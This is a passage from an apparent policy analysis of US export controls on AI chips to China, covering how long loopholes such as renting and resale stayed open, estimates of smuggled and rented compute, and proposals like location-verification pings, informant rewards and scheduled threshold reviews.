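On 12 November, before the rule arrived, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that some Chinese companies had asked data-centre operators about reserving capacity and that one large Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same. The companies feared that the scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act through Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). A service that began by 18 November could continue for the 90 days, while a later one needed a licence from the start if it exceeded the limit.

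Lenders reacted quickly. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report of 25 November that banks and funds had slowed or paused loans for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans totalling $7.8 billion were delayed, under further review or short of lenders, but Bloomberg reported no cancellations. Banks now want export-control clauses in the contracts. The rule is therefore already affecting unbuilt data centres, which BIS could not have achieved just by threatening existing operators.

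Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reportedly gave up a $150 million lease of Nvidia's B300 chips in Indonesia. It was already so short of chips that it had stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing its K3 model.

China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

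### Objections to the rule

The size of the limit will probably be one of the main disputes. Garcia Herrero says it is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, and the calculations above support this for any centre whose main customers are Chinese. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on both the limit and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS argues that the limit should be low because this much computing can train or run models useful for weapons design, cyber-attacks and espionage. The V3 example partly supports that argument, since a limit three times as high would have allowed DeepSeek's entire cluster.

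i2Coalition's 2024 complaint about what providers can know applies even more now. Exporters and data centres have to check whether customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners, or are using the computing on behalf of someone else. A reseller in Dubai may not tell a data centre in Johor who its clients are. BIS limited this burden by requiring a licence only above 12 million TPP, so operators can largely ignore small accounts, but they still have to notice if several belong to the same company.

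Another objection is that Chinese companies will turn to Huawei, as Nvidia argued over the H20. There are signs of this. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek ran the later stages of training for V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on about 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C processors. New data centres in northern and western China are filling with Ascend chips, and one site, Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, is planned to reach 800 megawatts.

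However, DeepSeek had chosen to train in China before the rule existed, and Beijing was already steering companies towards domestic chips, which those companies are also short of. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 200 million daily users, and serving them has been taking computing power away from training. Huxiu links such pressure to slower releases of new models and higher prices. If Huawei could easily have replaced the rented chips, Chinese companies would have had less reason to look for them as far away as the Nordic countries.

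### The open interval

The noticing time is zero, because BIS's own opinions had placed renting outside the EAR before it wrote the first chip controls.

| Part | New services | Services that already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing time | 0 days | 0 days |
| Decision time, 21 October 2022 to 16 November 2026 | 1,487 days | 1,487 days |
| Effect time | 3 days | 93 days |
| Open interval | 1,490 days | 1,580 days |

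BIS may not have understood in October 2022 how much renting would weaken the new controls. It clearly did by 17 October 2023, when it asked for comments on the problem. Counted from that date, the decision time would still be 1,126 days, about three-quarters of the open interval for new services.

The second column assumes that existing operators either get a licence or stop by 17 February 2027. If BIS grants many licences, Chinese companies will keep renting chips with its permission. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, so it could still change the limit before the February deadline.

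## How long the gaps stayed open and what passed through them

Regulators closed ten of the gaps in the seven cases at least once. They have never closed an eleventh, the servicing of Dutch and Japanese machines in advanced Chinese factories. Two more entries are in dispute because BIS says the licence requirements involved never lapsed.

| Gap | Opened | Noticed | Closing measure | Binding | Open interval (days) | Instrument |
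|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Nov 2022 | 8 Nov 2022 | 17 Oct 2023 | 23 Oct 2023 (Nvidia), 17 Nov 2023 (everyone) | 349 to 381 | BIS rule and a notice to Nvidia |
| H20 | Feb to May 2024 (disputed) | 9 Nov 2023 | 9 Apr 2025 | 9 Apr 2025 | 316 to 433 | Letter to Nvidia |
| Japanese tools | 7 Oct 2022 | 7 Oct 2022 | 23 May 2023 | 23 Jul 2023 | 289 | Japanese rule |
| Dutch DUV machines | 7 Oct 2022 | 7 Oct 2022 | 30 Jun 2023 | 1 Sep 2023, or 1 Jan 2024 with licences | 329 to 451 | Dutch rule |
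| High-bandwidth memory | 21 Oct 2022 | Feb 2024 (uncertain) | 2 Dec 2024 | 2 to 31 Dec 2024 | 773 to 802 | BIS rule |
| Resale through other countries | 21 Oct 2022 | by 17 Oct 2023 | 16 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026 | 1,490 | BIS rule, for five countries |
| Overseas subsidiaries | 21 Oct 2022 | by 17 Oct 2023 | 17 Oct 2023 | 17 Nov 2023 | 392 | BIS rule |
| Subsidiaries again (disputed) | 13 May 2025 | by 29 May 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 383 | Guidance |
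| Affiliates of listed companies | Counted from 21 Oct 2022 | 21 Oct 2022 | Late Sep 2025 | Late Sep 2025 | 1,075, then 390 more by 5 Dec 2026 | BIS rule, later suspended |
| Dies for Huawei, all foundries | 2023 (day unknown) | about 10 Oct 2024 | 16 Jan 2025 | 31 Jan 2025 | 397 to 761 | BIS rule, after a letter to TSMC |
| Foundry licence requirement (disputed) | 13 May 2025 | by 31 May 2026 | 16 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026 | 555 | BIS rule |
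| Renting abroad | 21 Oct 2022 | Known since 2009 | 16 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026, or 17 Feb 2027 for existing services | 1,490 to 1,580 | BIS rule |
| Servicing of tools | 7 Oct 2022 | 7 Oct 2022 | None | Not yet | 1,520 by 5 Dec 2026 | None |

The H20 range is wider than the one given earlier because Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, dates the first shipments to February 2024, while most other reports point to April or May.

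Published timelines don't always match the legal dates. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists the H20 as controlled in May 2025, a month after the letter, and the diffusion rule as rescinded by July 2025, about sixteen months before BIS formally removed it. On the two disputed entries, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) supports BIS, describing the May 2026 guidance as a reminder and stating that the foundry rule remained in effect.

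### Where the time went

Deciding was the longest stage in seven of the ten closed gaps. Noticing was the longest for high-bandwidth memory and for Huawei's dies, and the split between the two is unknown in the first subsidiary case. Across all ten gaps, deciding took about three-quarters of the days, noticing took a little under a quarter, and taking effect took about 3%, or 6% if the Dutch licences and the grace period for existing data centres are included.

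The gaps that depended on one company's products, the A800 and the H20, closed in roughly a year. The resale, renting and affiliate gaps took three to four years. Closing those meant restricting many sellers, some in friendly countries, so more people had reason to object.

Some of the time spent deciding was ordinary administrative delay. Miller & Chevalier describe heavy staff turnover at BIS and a long government shutdown in 2025 and early 2026, when licensing also slowed. BIS had planned to formally remove the diffusion rule by the end of September 2026 but missed that date by seven weeks.

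### Three counting errors

Adding up the lengths of overlapping gaps overstates the total time. The undisputed intervals in the table add up to roughly 9,000 days, or nearly 25 years, but only 1,520 days passed between 7 October 2022 and 5 December 2026. The right method is to count each day on which at least one gap was open, which gives a total of 1,520 days, the entire period.

Merging gaps is more informative when they give a buyer the same thing. For example, the A800 and H20 gaps both let Chinese companies import a recent Nvidia chip without a licence. They didn't overlap, and together they covered between 75% and 89% of the days from the A800's launch to the April 2025 letter.

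Some open days reflect government decisions to allow sales rather than slow regulation. In late May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China. In July it dropped the requirement, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government reopened those sales as part of a trade, and its January 2026 rule on the H200 was likewise a decision to allow sales.

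Counting exposure and delay separately avoids the problem. Exposure is the number of days buyers could use the gap, and it determines how much they got. Delay is the number of days the government wanted the gap closed but hadn't closed it. The H20's exposure was 316 to 433 days, but its delay was probably about eleven weeks. For renting, exposure was 1,490 days, and delay was at most 1,126 days if counted from BIS's request for comments in October 2023.

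The table also leaves out gaps that nobody has found. Sophgo's order is included only because an engineer in Canada took a Huawei processor apart. If similar orders remain undiscovered, the true average time to notice a gap is longer than the measured one. The intervals for the two gaps that are still open will also end up longer than the table shows. But BIS may have fixed some small gaps within weeks without anyone reporting them, and including those would lower the average. Even some known gaps are missing. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and the Congressional Research Service reports that BIS never put Honor on the Entity List. So the intervals describe these cases well but are a poor guide to how long a typical gap lasts.

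### A model of what passes through

The quantity that passes through a gap is the shipping rate added up over every day the gap is open:

Q = ∫ r(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here r(t) is the number of chips shipped per day and T is the open interval. If the rate is constant, this is simply

Q = r × T

Sales of a new chip usually grow. If they start at r₀ and grow exponentially at a rate g, then

Q = r₀ × (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g

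The H20 is the best chip to try this on, because Nvidia made it only for China and Epoch AI has estimated its quarterly sales from Nvidia's revenue and typical prices. Each estimate could be off by about 25%.

| Quarter | H20s sold |
|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 139,000 |
| April to June 2024 | 224,000 |
| July to September 2024 | 274,000 |
| October to December 2024 | 325,000 |
| January to March 2025 | 362,000 |
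| April to June 2025 | 153,000 |

The total is 1.48 million chips. The 2024 figures add up to 963,000, which agrees with the Institute for Progress's estimate of about a million, based on 2024 production. Unlicensed sales stopped on 9 April 2025, so the last figure probably comes mostly from converting Nvidia's fiscal quarters into calendar ones. The calculation therefore treats all 1.48 million chips as sold in the 433 days between 1 February 2024 and 9 April 2025.

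At a constant rate, that is about 3,400 chips a day. But sales rose 62% in the three quarters to early 2025, a pace that would multiply them by 1.9 in a year. With that growth, the model's estimate rises from about 2,300 chips a day at the start to about 4,900 at the end.

| If the letter had come | Fewer H20s, constant rate | Fewer H20s, growing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months earlier | 310,000 (21%) | 410,000 (27%) |
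| Six months earlier | 620,000 (42%) | 760,000 (51%) |

The growing rate fits the quarterly figures better. If the rate did grow, closing the gap three months earlier would have kept out chips worth nearly $5 billion, and closing it six months earlier would have halved the total. A day of delay at the end let through more than twice as many chips as a day at the start.

The effect was even stronger for the A800 and H800. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. Together they come to about 155,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed at 8 bits. Nvidia sold 57% of that computing power after 1 July 2023, as buyers moved to the faster H800. If the rule had been binding by that date, less than four months earlier than it was, China would have received under half as much computing power through this gap.

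### Chip generations and growth in supply

Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020, the H100 by October 2022 and the B200 in late 2024, according to Epoch AI. The next generation, Rubin, began shipping in the autumn of 2026. New generations therefore arrive a little over two years apart, so a gap of about a year lasts roughly half a generation.

A gap that lets through one fixed chip design matters less as newer chips get faster. The H20 had 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, so by the April 2025 letter the H20 had only about 6% of the speed of Nvidia's best chip. The resale and renting gaps did not shrink this way, because they depended on who the buyer was and where the chips were. They lasted almost two chip generations, and every new chip could pass through them as soon as it went on sale.

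World supply also grew quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Other measures have risen faster. The largest AI data centre has doubled in capacity every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and links as well as arithmetic, grew 4.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

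The model assumes that the chips installed for Chinese renters grew in step with world supply, at 2.5-fold a year. If so, 61% of the chips added during the renting gap's 1,490 days arrived in the final year. Closing the gap six months earlier would have prevented 38% of the additions, and closing it three months earlier 21%. Nobody has published a timeline of Chinese renting to check these estimates against, and renting may well have grown faster than world supply after the controls on purchases tightened.

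### Where buyers went next

So far the model assumes that a buyer who loses one route gets nothing instead. In practice some buyers switch:

Net reduction = computing power stopped × (1 − s)

where s is the share that they replace by other routes. Nobody has measured s directly, but the two chip closures give some idea.

In the third quarter of 2023, the last full quarter before the October rule, Chinese companies bought about 66,000 H100-equivalents of A800s and H800s. By the last quarter of 2024 they were buying about 49,000 H100-equivalents of H20s, and smugglers were bringing in about 52,000 more, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Together, these more than replaced the earlier quantity in just over a year. But world sales rose almost fivefold over the same period, so the share of new computing power going to China by these routes fell from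 about a sixth to about a twentieth. China's supply grew less than it otherwise would have.

The April 2025 letter stopped a flow of about 54,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China in roughly the next three months, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips equaled about 80% of the lost quarterly flow, but they replaced less than that because much of the smuggling would have happened anyway.

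On Epoch AI's central estimates, smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. If smuggling had only kept pace with world supply, it would have reached about 400,000. The extra 80,000 is roughly half of the H20 computing power that China would have bought from 9 April to the end of the year if it had kept buying at the earlier rate. The ranges around the smuggling estimates are so wide that the true share could be close to zero or to 100%.

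The smuggled chips were a much poorer replacement for H20s when it came to running trained models. To match one quarter's supply of H20s, each of the 24,000 smuggled chips would have needed 15 times an H20's memory bandwidth, and no chip came near that.

Chinese chips could replace few American ones in the short term, because Chinese factories were already selling all they could make. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues from this that American chip sales add to China's total without displacing Huawei's sales. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, and projects that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. The argument is weaker over several years, because sales that Nvidia loses can help Huawei grow.

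### Each route's share

The fullest breakdown is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up every route to the end of 2025 or thereabouts.

| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented or used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
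| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |

The total is about 2.8 million. A companion article by ChinaTalk reached the same total by instead estimating how much computing Chinese AI companies need. Its author admits that both estimates could be wrong and match only by coincidence.

Renting is the largest route, but its size is the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated it by counting known data centres and multiplying to allow for unknown ones. It doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on the rented chips from so far away, but Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly doing so by late 2025.

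The smuggling figure may be too low. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because it thinks more of the chips were Blackwells. It combined two methods. One starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents covered by indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Its central assumption is that only about a quarter of diverted chips come to light. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving, which is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

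Chinese-designed chips may have been made outside China. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which would need 1.9 million dies, and Huawei may have obtained 2.9 million from TSMC. TSMC could therefore have made all of them, although SMIC certainly made some. Lennart Heim, a researcher quoted by The Wire China, asks why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips itself. Huawei's chips account for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the national total. If most of the dies came through Sophgo, that gap supplied more computing power than the A800, H800 and H20 together.

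Estimates of China's share of world AI computing power differ mostly in which ways of getting it they count. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its later estimate from customs records, which probably include some smuggled chips, is about 10% since 2022, including China's own chips. ChinaTalk's total, which also counts rented chips, is about 14%.

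Closing the H20 gap three months earlier would have stopped about 61,000 H100-equivalents. China would have lost about 30,000 if buyers had replaced half of these through smuggling, or about 12,000 if they had replaced 80%. Even 12,000 is six times the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

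## Proposals for closing gaps faster, and the objections to them

Officials took far longer to decide what to do about gaps than to notice them, so better detection alone could remove less than a quarter of the delay. Cutting more would require acting before a full rule is ready or writing rules that already cover the next product.

### More "is informed" letters

Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that BIS can send a letter without first getting formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). If BIS had written to Nvidia 30 days after the first report of the A800, the gap would have been open for about five weeks instead of nearly a year.

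Letters work best when one company makes the product. That was true of three of the ten closed gaps: the A800, the H20 and the dies that TSMC made for Huawei. BIS could also have restricted high-bandwidth memory with three letters. But to stop resale or renting, it would have had to find and write to every trader and data-centre operator.

Anthropic, an American AI company, released its AI model Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the controls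 on 30 June, after 18 days.

The government imposed a binding restriction three days after a product's release. The stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the letter also unintentionally cut off American customers.

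The letter's legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a section of the EAR on military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also treated access to a model as an export, although the user only sends a prompt and receives an answer. That was hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing advice on cloud computing. When BIS restricted renting that November, it avoided the problem by controlling the chips.

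Letters can also treat competitors unequally. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. The company said the weaknesses at issue were minor and common to other models. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

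BIS could answer much of this by treating each letter as a stopgap. It published a general rule 42 days after its August 2022 letter to Nvidia, and a second rule 66 days after the TSMC letter took effect. It has never followed the April 2025 letter on the H20 with a rule covering all designers. If letters expired automatically after, say, 120 days, officials would be under pressure to write a general rule. But a useful restriction could lapse because the agencies couldn't agree in time.

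### A catch-all for chips designed around a limit

BIS could require a licence for any chip designed to fall just under a threshold. Raimondo promised something close to this in 2023, but BIS never wrote it into a rule.

Such a chip is hard to define. The designer's intentions would be hard to prove, and any numerical margin below the threshold would become a new threshold. BIS could instead require a licence for any data-centre chip whose maker sells it mainly to China and other D:5 countries. Nvidia said the H20 had no market outside China, so this rule would have covered it from the first sale. A designer might avoid the requirement by finding enough buyers elsewhere, but that would be difficult with a chip that is deliberately worse than the ordinary version.

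With a catch-all, the licence requirement would already exist when the chip went on sale. BIS might still take months to decide on an application, but no chips would ship in the meantime. The foundry presumption works the same way.

Exporters would object that they couldn't tell what was legal. McGuire, the former State Department official, said in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) that companies complained about unpredictability whenever the Biden administration updated its controls, even though those controls had published limits. A vague test would be even less predictable, because a company could comply with every published limit and still break the rules. It would also give officials power over almost any chip, which they could use as leverage in trade talks.

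A fast advance ruling would reduce the uncertainty. BIS already has 25 days to respond when an exporter notifies it about certain weaker chips, and it could answer questions about planned designs in the same time. Waiting would be a modest burden for chips like the H20, which Nvidia could make quickly by reusing an existing die.

A test can also cover too much. According to a study of computer controls that GAO reported on in 1998, limits set too low would become ineffective, damage the credibility of export controls and burden the industry unreasonably. The 2023 chip rule had a mild version of this problem because it covered a graphics card for gamers.

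### Reviewing thresholds on a schedule

The United States tried regular reviews with its earlier controls on fast computers, whose speed it measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the main limits for countries such as China and Russia, but omits two smaller increases in 1999 and 2000. The first two figures are the official definition of a supercomputer.

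| From | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) calculated that the performance limit for computer exports rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years, which means it doubled about every ten months. Computers improved so quickly that limits written for supercomputers soon covered ordinary office machines. Exporters then had to wait for the government to loosen the limits, whereas in the AI chip cases the delay was in tightening them.

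In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the limits every six months, according to *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) by the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was called until 2002. The Clinton administration kept roughly to this schedule until it left office. The next administration raised the limit after a year and then did not change it again until 2006.

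A law that Congress passed in 1997 slowed changes to computer export controls. It required exporters to notify the government before shipping computers above a certain speed to countries such as China. The President could raise that level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days, a period that Congress later cut to 60. President Clinton reported a new level of 28,000 MTOPS on 30 August 2000, and it took effect on 26 February 2001. By then Clinton had already reported the next level, 85,000 MTOPS, which replaced it 22 days later, on 20 March.

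The wait applied to any "new level" (*50 U.S.C. § 1211*), so it would also have delayed a stricter limit. A similar law for AI chips would give Chinese buyers two months' warning of each tightening.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the controls were ineffective because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers together. Clusters built from off-the-shelf parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licence limit. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS, the performance measure used in the controls, was "outdated and invalid". An advisory committee had examined three alternatives, but none would have solved the clustering problem.

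Not everyone thought clusters were a full substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, said they were harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found them less capable than a single fast machine. Even so, the government had good reason to replace MTOPS. Six-monthly reviews had repeatedly changed the MTOPS threshold without fixing the metric itself, which the government did not replace until 24 April 2006 (Federal Register, 2006). That was 1,953 days after GAO's report, longer than any open interval measured for AI chips.

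For AI chips, a fixed schedule would mainly limit how long BIS could put off a decision:

Longest open interval = time between reviews + drafting time + effect time

If reviews came every six months, drafting took two months and rules took effect a month later, a gap could stay open for at most nine months. A designer could sell a chip for nearly that long by launching it just after a review. Even so, a review in April 2023 could have stopped the A800 and H800 by July, nearly four months sooner than they were actually stopped.

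A schedule can't make officials act, though. BIS amended its chip rules three times in December 2024 and January 2025 without restricting the H20. Requiring BIS to explain each decision to Congress might help, but GAO found the President's explanations of the limits on computer exports inadequate in 2000, 2002 and 2006.

### Staff, data and expertise

In July 2026 BIS was asking Congress for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. More investigators should reduce the time it takes to notice gaps, especially those involving hidden buyers and smuggling routes. But halving that time for the ten closed gaps would have cut the total time they were open by only about 12%.

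Some Republicans doubted that enforcement was the right priority. Representative Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of funding more enforcement, and Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest pause since 2008. A staff shortage might slow additions, but it hardly explains why they stopped completely.

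Hiring technical staff could save more time than hiring investigators if the technical staff helped officials decide sooner. The Institute for Progress argued that the government had misjudged the H20 because it lacked such staff. In an older example, the government raised the computer limit to 190,000 MTOPS because it expected ten companies to sell machines that fast by early 2002. GAO contacted the companies for a 2002 audit and found that only one was making them. Commerce had relied largely on what the industry told it and had not formally studied foreign suppliers.

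BIS could rely partly on experts elsewhere in government. Kessler said that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses AI models, and the Energy Department's specialists helped with the first chip rule. But these experts have other work and may not be watching for new chips between rules. GAO found that BIS lacks a long-term workforce plan, which suggests that money alone won't give it the expertise it needs.

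Collecting better data might be a cheaper way to close gaps faster. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to make companies report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled chips. McGuire pointed out that sellers don't have to tell the government about sales that need no licence. BIS may therefore not know how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during the year of doubt about the headquarters test. A reporting requirement would have given BIS those figures while it was deciding whether to restrict the sales.

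Companies would have to do more paperwork and trust BIS with commercial secrets. That trust may now be harder to win. On 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's licences for China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Publication helps outsiders check BIS's work, but it may make companies more careful about what they put in an application.

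### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to show whether they had been diverted to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections, declarations by companies, and "pings" that measure how far a chip is from a known server.

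In a ping check, the server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs its answer with a secret key so that another machine can't easily answer for it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so:

Greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip in Johor answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km from the server. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that an implausibly wide range of possible locations would be a warning sign.

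The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate by IAPS, an AI policy think tank, that a verification system could take as little as six months to set up and need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at most the price of about 1,000 H20s, and physical inspections would cost extra.

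A more serious limitation is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Pings would therefore have done nothing about chip rentals, or about Chinese subsidiaries that kept their chips in Malaysia. They would mostly help BIS find smuggled chips and notice when resellers moved to a new country.

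CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, concludes that location checks would produce useful leads at a feasible cost but have significant shortcomings. It recommends combining pings with inspections, and letting companies try different methods before BIS chooses one. Adding inspections seems sensible, since a chip that stops responding might be in China or might be switched off, and someone would have to visit the site to find out.

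The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises that deadline. It also criticises the bill's reference to "periodic" inspections, because an operator who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Commerce could prevent this by making the inspections unannounced.

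By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill and two other chip measures in the annual defence bill. The others were the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. If the President signed the package on 31 December and it kept the committee's deadline, the location requirement might not apply until the end of 2027.

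### Rewards for informants

An employee or freight agent can know things a ping can't reveal, such as who really owns a buyer or whose design a foundry is making. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay informants a share of the fines that result from their tips. It is not among the three measures in the defence package.

Rewards could have exposed Sophgo's order much sooner, since people at the companies involved presumably knew where the design came from. They would be less useful for gaps like the A800 or renting, because a legal sale leads to no fine. A fixed payment for evidence of a new legal route would partly solve this, though BIS would have to decide what the evidence was worth. BIS would also need staff to sort good tips from false ones, and an informant in China could face serious danger.

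### The case for taking longer

Hurried decisions can also open gaps, and the clearest case is the May 2025 announcement on the diffusion rule. Even Moolenaar, who supported dropping the rule, blamed the announcement for the doubt about foundries, according to the House Select Committee on China. A few more days of drafting might have prevented that doubt and the doubt about Chinese subsidiaries.

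Extra time doesn't guarantee a better rule. BIS and other agencies worked on the first chip rule for months and still included the test that let Nvidia sell the A800. It seems to matter more whether someone who knows the products checks the draft for loopholes. A few outside engineers could do that in a week, although they might leak the draft.

Companies lose money when a restriction arrives without warning, as Nvidia did on the H20. But at the rate Nvidia was selling H20s by then, another 30 days would have let nearly 150,000 more into China. To spare Nvidia some of the loss, BIS would have had to allow those sales, compensate the company, or help it find another use for the parts.

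Allies may resent sudden decisions even when these aren't aimed at them. McGuire thought the June 2026 letter would make allied governments nervous because it cut off their citizens too. Relaxing a control without allies' agreement can also cause trouble. In 2002, State Department officials told GAO that raising the computer limit without the consent of other Wassenaar members might make future agreements harder to reach. Consultation is more valuable for chipmaking tools, where the United States needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation, than for a chip that only Nvidia sells.

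Reason (2025) argues that the controls have pushed China towards self-sufficiency while doing little to slow its AI industry. Beijing can also help its own chipmakers whatever Washington does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Beijing can limit imports of American chips, or approve them only for companies that also buy Chinese ones.

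The objection that restrictions encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei is mainly about how strict the controls should be. A restriction that arrives a year late still has that effect, and it gives those companies an extra year to stock up on American chips. Someone who thinks the restriction is a mistake should oppose it at any speed. For those who support it, the problems caused specifically by speed are drafting errors, stranded stock and poor consultation. When there are only a few sellers, BIS can restrict sales with a temporary letter while it drafts the rule carefully and consults on it. Resale and renting involve too many sellers for this, so sales continue while BIS does that work.
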